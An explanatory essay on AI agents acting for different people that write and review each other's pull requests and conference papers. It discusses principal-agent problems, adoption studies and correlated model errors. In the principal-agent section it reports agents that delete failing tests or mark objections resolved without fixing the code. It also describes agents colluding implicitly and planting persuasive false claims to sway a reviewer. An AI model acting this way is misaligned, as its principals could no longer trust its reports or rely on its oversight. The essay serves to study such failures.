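# When AI agents for different people submit and review each other's work

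## Two agents and the people they act for

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. People use agents to prepare work that someone else will accept or reject, such as a software change, a bid for a contract, a research paper or an appeal against a moderator's decision. The recipient may also use an agent to decide whether to accept it. The two people may then know nothing about each other, while their agents do most of the writing and reading.

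Suppose a user of an open-source program (one whose code anybody may read and propose to change) notices that it prints dates in the wrong order and asks a coding agent for a fix. The agent copies the code, edits three files, adds a test and opens a pull request, the usual way to propose a change to a project on the hosting site GitHub. The project's maintainer, who has the authority to merge or refuse the change, doesn't know the user, but has also installed an agent, which reviews each pull request when it arrives. Within minutes, the maintainer's agent posts two objections. The user's agent sends a correction, and the maintainer's agent marks the change as ready before either person has read any of it.

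The example is hypothetical, but the maintainers of OpenClaw work under much the same conditions. OpenClaw is a personal AI assistant that Peter Steinberger began as a weekend project in November 2025. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, the maintainers describe contributors who used automation to open hundreds of pull requests, and say they use AI tools of their own to review such work. The project also runs a review bot, ClawSweeper, but it works through a queue, according to OpenClaw's *Pull request review flow*, so contributors may wait longer than a few minutes.

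### Principals, agents and two kinds of error

A *principal* is the person or organisation that an agent acts for and that answers for what the agent does. In the example, the user is the principal of the *contributing agent*, which prepares and submits the work. The maintainer, or the whole project if several people share authority, is the principal of the *reviewing agent*, which evaluates it. The Linux distribution Fedora makes the contributor's responsibility explicit in its rules. *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* (Brooks, 2025) states that the contributor "is always the author and is fully accountable", whatever tools helped.

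The reviewing agent can make two kinds of error. A *false acceptance* is a bad submission that the agent accepts, and the false acceptance rate is the share of bad submissions it accepts. A *false rejection* is a good submission that the agent rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of good submissions it rejects. Neither rate is a share of accepted work, so neither shows how much of that work is bad. Suppose an agent accepts 10% of bad submissions and rejects 25% of good ones. If 1,000 submissions arrive and half are good, it accepts 375 good ones and 50 bad ones. If 900 of the 1,000 are bad, it accepts 75 good ones and 90 bad ones, so more than half of the accepted work is bad even though the agent's error rates haven't changed.

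"Good" and "bad" here mean good and bad by the standard of the reviewing side's principal. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026), a maintainer of the query engine Apache DataFusion, complains about AI-generated code that is "correct" but "solves the wrong problem", or one nobody has. Such a change may pass every automated test, but accepting it is still a false acceptance if the project has no use for it.

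### What review is for

Researchers who study software teams have long found that review does more than catch mistakes. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) lists four goals from that research: finding defects, enforcing style, passing knowledge between colleagues and keeping a team aware of how its code is changing. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) adds shared ownership, design feedback and informal mentoring. It is enough to distinguish three purposes of review across code, bids, papers and appeals: keeping bad work out, improving the work, and giving someone grounds to answer for the decision.

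Of the goals of code review, keeping out bad work is the one best preserved when agents both write and review the code. A reviewing agent can run the tests and search the whole codebase at any hour. Monperrus concludes that agents can now serve every goal of review at lower cost than people, and that mandatory human review of agent-written code offers only the appearance of assurance. That conclusion is easier to accept for faults visible in the code than for a change that works but doesn't fit the project, because the maintainer's plans may not be recorded anywhere the agent can look.

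Review between agents still improves the text, because the contributing agent can act on objections, but the people involved may learn less. Apache DataFusion's *Contributor guide* recommends reviewing partly because it "helps the reviewer to learn the codebase", and a maintainer who hands the reading to an agent gives that up. The contributor may learn just as little. Lamb (2026), in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, describes review comments that get what look like unedited AI replies within minutes, and says "I learn little from these exchanges". Monperrus expects agents to fill the gap by writing explanations when a change goes in, but concedes that informal two-way conversation may shrink. People would still have to read those explanations to learn from them, and the maintainer installed the agent in order to read less.

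The third purpose requires a person. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) says that reviewing tools "cannot themselves bear responsibility". Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, add that an approval on a pull request shows only that a party with authority approved it, not what that party understood. This was already true when a colleague clicked "approve" after a glance, but agents widen the gap between approval and understanding. Farrag and Saber compare two documents from the coding tool Cursor. Its terms of service make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, while its documentation describes a product that evaluates a pull request and records the result as an approval. If the change later fails, the user is responsible for explaining it but may not be able to.

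Projects can choose how much weight to give an agent's review. GitHub has a preview setting, off by default, that lets an approval from its Copilot reviewer satisfy a project's approval rule just as a teammate's would. OpenClaw treats a positive result from ClawSweeper as "supporting evidence, not maintainer approval". Even Monperrus would keep human approval for regulated code, where a named person must be legally accountable. People affected by other decisions, such as a losing bidder or a suspended user, can also ask for reasons. An agent can supply material for the answer, such as the tests it ran and the files it read, but a person must look at that material before relying on it. Lamb reports that maintainers increasingly approve pull requests on what seems to be a coding agent's approval alone.

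### One owner or two

The problem is simpler when one person runs both models, one to write and another to check. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) studies this arrangement. A writer model drafts a program, a reviewer model inspects it, and the process succeeds if the final program is more correct than the draft. The person running the models sets both prompts and has one goal, so if the reviewer is too lenient, they can rewrite its instructions or swap the model and run the pair again.

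The user wants the date fix in the next release. The maintainer wants code that the project can maintain, because, as AutoGPT engineer Nicholas Tindle points out in GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, whoever merges a change does the upkeep from then on. These interests usually overlap, since both people gain from a sound fix, but sometimes they barely do. OpenClaw's maintainers told GitHub about people who copied other contributors' pull requests to collect merges, which the project displayed as a badge of trust, and about a company that used an automated pull request to promote its product.

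Neither side normally sees the other's instructions. The maintainer cannot tell whether the contributing agent worked from a careful brief or from a one-line request to find something to fix, which is why Steinberger values transcripts of the contributor's session with the agent. A contributor, however, may be able to read some of the reviewing agent's instructions and edit them in the same submission. According to GitHub, Copilot's reviewer reads its project-specific instructions from the branch that contains the proposed changes.

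Finally, neither principal can reset or retrain the other's agent. A maintainer can leave instruction files in the project's code for visiting agents to read. AutoGPT does this, but its first files were written for Anthropic's Claude, and agents from other companies ignored them. A maintainer can also set conditions of entry or close the pull request. An owner can fix a fault in their own writing agent, but a maintainer who finds a fault in a contributor's agent can only refuse the work, and another contributor may soon submit work from the same agent with the same fault. Some projects have gone back to having a single owner for both the writing and reviewing agents. MacManus (2026) reports in *PRs NOT Welcome* that Flue and tldraw accept no outside pull requests and have their own agents write the changes instead.

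### Different principals, same model

Two agents that act for different people may run on the same model, so their judgements may not be independent. A *model* is the trained network that produces the text. A *product* combines one or more models with instructions, tools and an interface, and a principal usually chooses a product. The company CodeRabbit, for example, sells a code-review product of the same name. CodeRabbit (2026) says the models behind its reviews include some from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both OpenAI (2025) and Anthropic describe the company as a customer. OpenAI also sells the coding agent Codex, and Anthropic sells Claude Code. A user who writes code with Claude Code and a maintainer who reviews it with CodeRabbit may therefore be using the same model, even though they bought their products from different companies.

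Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, sort reviews by whether the author and reviewer are the same product, but caution that these categories may not match the boundaries between vendors or models. They count Google's coding agent Jules and Google's Gemini Code Assist as different products, for instance. Maintainers also cannot always choose which model reviews the code, because GitHub runs Copilot's reviewer on a mix of models and does not let users switch them. Scientific Python recommends that contributors disclose which model they used, so that a reviewer can pick one from another family.

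An episode from OpenClaw shows what sameness might look like. Six people independently fixed the same bug in its web search, and two of them submitted pull requests with identical titles 94 minutes apart. Bathija (2026), in *A statistical study of PRs opened on openclaw/openclaw*, attributes the duplication to contributors using the same few coding agents. Bathija works for Greptile, which sells a reviewing agent. An annoying bug can attract six fixes without AI, so the identical titles are more suggestive than the number of fixes.

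### The principal-agent problem, on both sides

Economists use "agent" for anyone who acts on behalf of another, the principal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the standard account of what can go wrong to Michael Jensen and William Meckling, who in 1976 divided the cost of delegation into what the principal spends on watching the agent, what the agent spends on assuring the principal, and the loss that remains after both. A principal who gives an agent more freedom spends less on watching but risks a larger remaining loss.

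*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) separates two causes. *Hidden information* is what the agent knows about itself or its goods before the deal but the principal does not, as when a used-car seller knows the car is faulty. *Hidden action* is what the agent does unseen after taking the job. In the paper's example, a gold mine owner cannot see how hard a worker digs. A good find brings $2,000 and a poor one $500, and hard work raises the chance of a good find from one third to two thirds. With a fixed wage, which the example sets at zero, the worker slacks and the owner expects $1,000. If the owner pays $100 for each good find, the worker also gains from working hard, and the owner expects about $1,433 after the bonus.

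The problem can arise even if an AI agent doesn't dislike the work. An agent told to close support tickets quickly may close them without resolving the issues, because that satisfies the instruction as written.

Rauba and colleagues consider a hierarchy of one supervisor and the agents below it. A review between strangers involves two such relationships. On the contributor's side, the user sees that the tests pass but may not see that the agent deleted a failing test to get that result. GitHub describes a real instance of hidden action, in which some agents mark a reviewer's objections as resolved without changing the code. AutoGPT now requires a link to the commit (the saved change) that fixed each objection.

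The maintainer has the same trouble with the reviewing agent. The maintainer can't tell for sure from its verdict how thoroughly it read the change or which faults it tends to miss. Some gaps are documented. GitHub notes, for example, that Copilot's reviewer skips files that manage dependencies, the outside packages a program relies on. A maintainer who hasn't read that note could take a clean review as approval of a change that swaps in a dangerous package.

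When both agents fail on the same submission, both principals receive favorable reports. The maintainer also cannot use the mine owner's remedy, because the maintainer does not employ the contributing agent and cannot rewrite its rewards. The only incentives the maintainer can offer are acceptance, refusal and the rules for submitting at all.

### Four distortions

A reviewing agent makes both random and systematic errors. The systematic ones matter more because the submission also comes from an AI agent.

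A *shared blind spot* is a kind of fault that the contributing agent tends to make and the reviewing agent tends to miss. Both might overlook, say, that a date calculation breaks on 29 February.

Reviewing agents may also prefer machine-written text because of *self-preference*, a model's tendency to rate its own output, or text like it, above equally good work. An agent with this bias would score a bid drafted by a model above one written by a person, even if both offered the same price and delivery date.

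*Adversarial persuasion* is text that one side's agent writes to sway the other side's verdict by something other than the work's merit, such as a note in a pull request falsely claiming that the security team has cleared the change.

*Implicit collusion* occurs when agents on the two sides, without explicitly agreeing to, settle into a pattern that serves them and harms a principal. Over months, a supplier's agent might stop disputing small deductions while the buyer's agent stops querying large invoices, and both would close their files on time.

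## How often agents already review agents' work

Most public evidence about agents reviewing each other's work comes from software development and research conferences. GitHub keeps an open record of who commented on a pull request and when, and some conferences publish the reviews of the papers they receive. Neither record reliably shows what an agent wrote, so researchers have to infer it from other evidence.

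### Pull requests with an agent on each side

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb searched public GitHub activity from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 and found 4,563,819 pull requests that looked agent-written. They counted a pull request only if it contained text that a particular product adds, such as Claude Code's co-author credit, or, for some products, came from an account the vendor controls. A branch name beginning with "codex/" was not enough, because any user can type one. This test removed 38% of the candidates and left 2,830,284 agent-written pull requests. The real number is higher, since users can delete a product's signature and some ways of merging remove it.

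AI products reviewed 248,641 (8.8%) of those pull requests. The product that wrote the change also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269, or 1.6% of all the agent-written pull requests. Both counts include the 4,773 pull requests that received both kinds of review.

Nearly all of this activity is recent. In the first quarter of 2025, the researchers found 40 reviews by the same product and 57 by a different product. By the third quarter, those counts had risen to 57,080 and 25,492. The starting numbers are so small because many autonomous coding agents came out only in early 2025. The researchers end the comparison at September 2025 because the archive lags in recording some details.

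| Product that wrote the change | Reviewed by the same product | Reviewed by a different product | Same-product share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 166,442 | 7,515 | 95.7% |
| OpenAI Codex | 37,247 | 31,601 | 54.1% |
| Devin | 3,811 | 1,171 | 76.5% |
| Cursor | 0 | 2,309 | 0% |
| Claude Code | 10 | 2,042 | 0.5% |
| Amazon Q | 535 | 48 | 91.8% |
| Google Jules | 0 | 478 | 0% |

Copilot's reviews of its own work make up 80% of the same-product total. Codex wrote about 70% of the changes that a different product reviewed, and Copilot was its most common reviewer. The zero for Jules is due more to the product's design than to anyone's choice, since Jules writes pull requests but never appears in the data as a reviewer.

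Reviews were usually short. Copilot averaged 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those of other products. Devin and Amazon Q also commented more on their own work, while Codex averaged about 0.9 comments on both. The higher counts are only weak evidence that products don't go easy on their own code, because a few pull requests with very many comments produced most of the gap, and products' own and others' pull requests may differ in the size of the changes and the projects they came from. The number of comments is also a poor measure of strictness, since ten remarks about variable names may matter less than one about a security hole.

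The median wait for the first AI review was 1.2 minutes when a different product reviewed the change and 4.7 minutes when the same product did. That difference probably comes from the mix of reviewers, because Gemini Code Assist took a median of half a minute and Copilot nearly 18 minutes. The researchers also had usable times for only 32% of the same-product cases, against 79% of the others. With waits this short, a maintainer who wants to form an opinion before seeing the agent's review has very little time.

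### Owners, models and correctness

These figures don't measure how often the two agents worked for different people, because Selvanayagam and Ghaleb recorded only which products were used. If a developer writes code with Codex and has Copilot check it before merging it into their own project, the review counts as different-product, even though both agents work for the same person. If a stranger submits a change written with Copilot and the maintainer's Copilot reviews it, the review counts as same-product, even though the agents work for different people. The number of reviews between strangers' agents could therefore be higher or lower than 45,269.

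Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, studied pull requests that people had opened with an agent's help in popular projects. They used Git's record of who last edited each line to check whether the contributor already had code in the project. In 67.5% of cases the contributor had none, compared with 61.0% for pull requests without AI. Someone with no code in a project is less likely to be its maintainer, so many of these contributions probably went from one principal to another.

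But 87% of these apparent newcomers' merged AI-assisted pull requests had no comment or review from any other person, and the average time to close was about four hours. Of the merged pull requests from newcomers who didn't use AI, 23% had no comment or review, and the average time to close was nearly four days. Gao and colleagues suggest that the AI-assisted changes may have been easy ones. Some of the newcomers may also have been insiders. The study did not link several usernames belonging to one person, and it measured ownership just before each project's first AI-assisted pull request, so anyone who joined the team later would count as an outsider.

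The model behind each product is also unknown, so a review by a different product may still come from the same model that wrote the code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb did not check whether the reviews were correct, and nobody established which changes were bad, so their counts cannot be used to calculate a false acceptance rate. They report that 35.0% of CodeRabbit's comments on Claude Code's changes were about restructuring working code, compared with 10.5% of its comments on Copilot's. This difference might reflect the tasks people give each agent, or the projects they work on, as much as anything about the reviewer.

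### How often a person takes part

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb had data only on AI reviews, so a person may also have reviewed any of the same pull requests. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counts both AI and human reviews. It covers 33,596 agent-written pull requests in projects with at least 100 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity. Of these, 20,621 (61.4%) had no review. Of the other 12,975, agents alone reviewed 7,625, people alone reviewed 1,316, and both reviewed 4,034. The last group is 31.1% of the reviewed pull requests, although the paper's text gives 40.34%.

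84% of the agent-written pull requests had no recorded human involvement. An agent reviewed about 35% of them, roughly four times the share that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found. Popular projects may be more likely to install a reviewing agent, and the two studies also identified agents differently.

The 84% may include agent-written code that someone read, because a maintainer can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment. The study could not distinguish this from merging it unread. Human-written code also often lacks recorded human involvement. When Duma and colleagues compared pull requests within the same projects, people visibly took part in 30.1% of the agent-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones.

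Among the reviewed pull requests in those projects, 25.2% of the human-written ones had only human reviewers, compared with 8.1% of the agent-written ones. About a quarter of people's comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as "@coderabbit fix lint failure", compared with 1.6% on human-written changes. The remaining comments include serious criticism but also remarks as brief as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). Anyone using comment counts as evidence that people oversee a project's agents should at least exclude the instructions.

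*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller figure for agents reviewing agents. Of 278,790 conversations attached to particular lines of code in 300 projects, only 928, or 0.3%, began with an agent commenting on an agent's code, and in 94% of those the same agent had written the code. The method explains much of the gap. Authorship was judged by the account that opened the pull request, so code that Claude Code wrote but a user submitted under their own name would count as human-written. The data also go back to 2022, before most of these agents existed.

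### What changes when agents review

In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, the same researchers (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) measured what happened when projects adopted AI reviewers. They followed 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 projects from May 2022 to February 2026, and divided each project's history into three periods: before any generative AI reviewer, after the first language-model reviewer, and after the first reviewing agent. The simpler language-model reviewers generate comments from the change itself, while agents can also search the project and run tools. People submitted most of the pull requests, so the study covers AI review in general, not only agents reviewing agents.

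The researchers measured speed as days from opening a pull request to the final decision, per thousand lines changed. Projects that had adopted AI reviewers gradually went from 8.5 days to 6.0 after agents arrived. Those that had made little use of language-model reviewers and then quickly adopted agents went from 10.4 to 5.9. Projects that had adopted language-model reviewers early and heavily started at 5.4 days and showed no significant change.

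Dividing by lines of code could exaggerate the gain. In the two groups that got faster, agents more often took part in reviewing large changes, and a large change that takes as long as a small one looks faster on this measure. But this probably doesn't explain the whole speed-up, because in the same two groups, pull requests that an agent reviewed first, or that several agents reviewed, were also less likely to take more than two days in total.

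Review quality did not improve along with speed, but the study's definition of quality matters here. The researchers did not count the bugs that got through. They looked for six warning signs in the review process:

- a decision that took more than two days
- a change of more than 500 lines
- more than three rounds of requested changes
- a missing description or lack of context
- no reviewer other than the author
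- one reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests

At least one sign appeared in 69–76% of pull requests that only people reviewed, and in 78–94% of those where AI took part. Most of the difference came from the last sign, which rose from 16% with human reviewers to 53% with agents. A project that installs one agent to review every pull request will trigger that sign automatically. The sign is a fair warning about relying on a single point of view, which matters if the reviewer shares a blind spot with the contributors' agents, but it isn't evidence that more faults reached the code.

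People's responses to the agents are more worrying. When an agent reviewed first or several agents took part, the agents posted a summary of the change in 75–95% of cases, and a person then typically added one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change. That person may have read the code carefully, but they could have written the same comment after reading only the summary.

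Contributors often ignore reviewing agents' suggestions. In the 300 projects of *Human-AI Synergy*, they adopted 16.6% of the edits that agents suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested. But agents made so many more suggestions that the number adopted was almost equal, about 14,600 from agents and 14,500 from people. Contributors did not adopt the agents' other 73,000 or so suggestions. Of the conversations that agents started, 85–87% ended after the first comment. Over 95% of agents' comments proposed improvements or pointed out defects, while people asked more questions about why a change was needed.

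Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, compared merge rates for agent-written pull requests that had received comments but no formal approval or request for changes. Projects merged 127 of 281 pull requests (45.2%) when only review bots had commented, and 804 of 1,176 (68.4%) when only people had. When both had commented, the rate was between 61% and 68%. The researchers conclude that reviewing agents should assist people rather than replace them.

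That advice may be sound, but these merge rates only weakly support it. People tend to comment on changes they care about, so a pull request with only automated comments may be one the maintainers never wanted. The sample also leaves out every pull request without a comment on the code, so it misses any change in which an agent found nothing to criticise. A lower merge rate might even be a good result if the agents had exposed bad work, but nobody can tell correct rejections from false ones without knowing which changes deserved to pass.

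Chowdhury and Ferdous also suspected that unhelpful comments caused people to abandon pull requests. They looked at the 98 pull requests that received only automated review and were closed without being merged, and searched the comments for words linked to crashes, security holes, design problems and similar concerns. In 60% of these pull requests, at most about three in ten comments contained such words. But a comment can be useful without containing any of them, and the researchers did not run the same search on merged pull requests. If the comments there were just as unhelpful, unhelpful comments wouldn't explain why the 98 weren't merged.

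### Conference papers

At a research conference the principals are easier to tell apart. Authors submit papers, other researchers review them at the organisers' request, and the organisers decide which to accept. A reviewer can have a model write their review, or the conference can commission one from a model directly.

The best-known figures for the first kind come from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-generated text, ran its detector on the 2026 conference's 19,490 submissions and 75,800 reviews (Plagiarism Today, *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*, 2025). *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the detector labelled 15,899 of the reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some sign of AI use in more than half.

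The papers contained less machine-written text than the reviews. Pangram classed 61% of papers as mostly human-written and found that 9% had more than half AI text. Several hundred appeared to be entirely AI-generated, and the organisers had already removed some others before the analysis. Nobody has published how often fully AI-generated reviews went to papers with mostly AI text. If those reviews were spread at random, about 2% of all reviews would fit that description. Since each paper had almost four reviews, around 60% of papers would have received at least one fully AI-generated review.

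Pangram ran the same detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and it labelled none of them fully AI-generated. The company says the detector wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 human-written texts. At that rate it would wrongly flag about eight of the 75,800 reviews, so false alarms on purely human writing cannot account for the 15,899 it flagged. However, these are the company's own tests, and testing on old reviews cannot show whether a person made the judgements in a flagged review. A reviewer might read the paper, write rough notes and ask a model to turn them into prose. The text could then look fully AI-generated even though the judgement was the reviewer's.

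Reviews with more AI text gave higher scores, which Emi takes as evidence that reviewers were leaving the judgement to AI as well as the writing. The scores are consistent with that, but reviewers who rely on AI might also be more generous, or less expert, to begin with.

A survey of reviewers at another conference also found that undisclosed use is common. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes an experiment at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which had over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. The organisers banned some reviewers from using language models and allowed others limited help, assigning part of the pool at random. In the anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted to using a model anyway. This is close to Pangram's 21%, but Pangram's figure is the share of reviews apparently written entirely by a model,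 whereas the survey counted reviewers who used one at all. Only 1,486 people answered the survey, and some who broke the ban may have chosen not to respond.

The choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or final decisions. Many reviewers broke the rules they were under, so this result compares the two policies as people followed them, not reviews with and without AI.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) openly commissioned AI reviews for its 2026 conference. The conference received nearly 29,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). All 22,977 papers that went to full review received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two from people, so an agent reviewed any agent-drafted paper that reached that stage. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate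 Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, call this the largest deployment to date.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system worked. A model examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to check the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Reviewing the whole batch took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer, so the people running the conference still made every decision.

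In a survey that drew 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in spotting technical errors. But they also found the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues and make technical errors. Among the reviewers and senior committee members, 49.4% agreed that the AI review had missed something a person would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. The respondents were volunteers who knew which reviews came from AI, so their opinions are better evidence that people found the reviews useful than that the reviews were correct.

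Authors now get similar help before they submit. For its 2027 conference, ICLR (2026) offered them a week of free access to a Google tool that criticises draft papers, and promised that reviewers would not see the results. ICML authors used the tool earlier in the year, and 31% of respondents with experimental results said its feedback had led them to run new experiments. Such feedback may well improve the papers, but it also changes what a later AI review can add because, as Emi points out, an author who has already asked a model for criticism has probably seen the obvious objections that another model will raise.

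## Choosing a reviewer that does not share the contributor's blind spots

A reviewing agent helps only where it doesn't repeat the contributing agent's mistakes. Suppose two agents each get 20% of items wrong. The reviewer will catch all of the contributor's mistakes if the two fail on different items, but none if they fail on the same ones. Both agents are equally accurate in either case, so a maintainer can't choose a reviewer from accuracy figures alone.

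### Why two agents fail on the same items

Engineers studied this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from the same requirements, and the system compares the outputs. The Airbus A310 used two programs in this way to control its wing slats and flaps. Engineers justified the method by assuming that the versions fail independently. If so, two programs that each fail once in a thousand runs would fail together once in a million.

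Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why that calculation is usually too hopeful. Their model gives each input a difficulty, which is the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. The same reasoning applies to review. Let *t* be the probability that an item defeats an agent, so that a contributing agent gets it wrong with probability *t* and a reviewing agent misses the fault with probability *t*. Both then fail on that item with probability *t*². Averaged over all items, the rate of joint failure is

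E[*t*²] = (E[*t*])² + Var(*t*)

E[*t*] is the average difficulty, and (E[*t*])² is the joint failure rate that independence predicts. The variance, Var(*t*), measures how much difficulty differs between items. It is never negative, so the true rate can't be lower than the prediction, and the two are equal only if every item is equally hard.

Suppose *t* is 0.05 for half the items and 0.35 for the other half. The average is 0.20, so if the agents' failures were independent, both would fail on 4% of items. The true figure is 6.25%, the average of 0.05² and 0.35², and the extra 2.25 percentage points are the variance of *t*.

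The difference looks larger from the maintainer's side. The contributing agent gets 20% of items wrong, and both agents fail on 6.25%, so the reviewer misses 31% of the contributor's faults. The reviewer would miss only 20% on an even mix of hard and easy items, but seven in eight of the contributor's faults are on the hard ones. Adding a second reviewer of the same kind also helps less than expected, because all three agents fail on 2.15% of items, compared with 0.8% if their failures were independent.

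The agents don't need to communicate or come from the same company for this to happen, but the formula assumes that the same items are hard for both. If an item has difficulty *t* for the contributor and *s* for the reviewer, the joint failure rate is E[*t*]E[*s*] + Cov(*t*, *s*). The covariance is positive if the two tend to find the same items hard, and negative if items that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. With the numbers above, if the reviewer's hard items were exactly the contributor's easy ones, both agents would fail on 1.75% of items, compared with the 4% that independence predicts. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that deliberately use different methods, and shows that this diversity makes simultaneous failure less likely.

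### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson directly tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared their results with those of a well-tested reference program.

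Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of tests, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Students at different universities made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when they form an angle of 180 degrees. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs.

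One explanation Knight and Leveson offer is that compilers and tests catch individual slips but miss the misunderstandings that many people share. If so, because contributing agents usually run the tests before submitting, the faults that reach a reviewing agent are disproportionately misunderstandings that it may share.

The experiment covered a single problem, and no program was longer than about a thousand lines. Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the independence calculation implied, not that it was useless.

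### How alike language models' mistakes are

How often two models agree is a poor measure of whether they share weaknesses. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. They used answers from 71 models on the public leaderboard Helm and 349 on another run by the company Hugging Face.

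On Helm, each question had three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrong would pick the same option a third of the time by chance. Pairs of models did so 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2.2 on Helm. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where agreement was about 5.5 points higher when one model in a pair was a standard deviation more accurate, and rose further if both were accurate. Two Helm models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no published connection between the models.

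Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a different measure, calculated as (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement). Observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from the probabilities it assigns. Expected agreement is the chance that two independent models of the same accuracy would do so. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and higher scores mean more similar mistakes. The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate bands.

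Goel and colleagues checked whether stronger models agree more only because the questions they still get wrong are unusually hard, and found that similarity rose only slightly with difficulty. Mistakes in the answer key could also create false agreement, since two models that are both right would appear to share an error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested for this with 15 small models that estimated quantities. Removing the 5.5% of items with suspect answers changed the average error by only about 5%. The models' errors correlated at about 0.65 on the measures least affected by extreme items (1 would be a perfect match), and models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others.

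Other 2026 studies found much the same in specialist work:

- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, while the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

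Even a large panel of reviewers can miss errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that the average correlation between pairs of models understates how often a whole panel fails, even with only one model from each provider. All 15 frontier models in one pool were wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one set and on 6 of 200 in a harder set.

These studies measure how models answer questions, and reviewing an answer is a different task. An agent that would have written the date calculation incorrectly may still notice that someone else's version breaks on 29 February. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) is slightly more relevant to review because it measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, out of all the questions that at least one of them gets wrong. If one model is right, a person can investigate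 the disagreement.

### A reviewer from another family

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured how often two reviews find the same faults. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five faults in each. Claude and models from two other developers then reviewed them. When Claude reviewed the same piece in two fresh sessions, both sessions found 52% of the faults that either found. For Claude paired with an outside model, the overlap was 37–46%.

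One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted faults, against 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found almost as many faults as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. The scoring may also have been unfair to Claude, because it matched the wording of each review against descriptions in Korean, and 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English.

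The best reviewer also seemed to depend on the kind of work. On a measure that combines faults found with false alarms, Claude in a fresh session scored higher than every outside reviewer on code but lower than all of them on tutorials. Song suggests that a model may understand its own programming habits better than an outsider does, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

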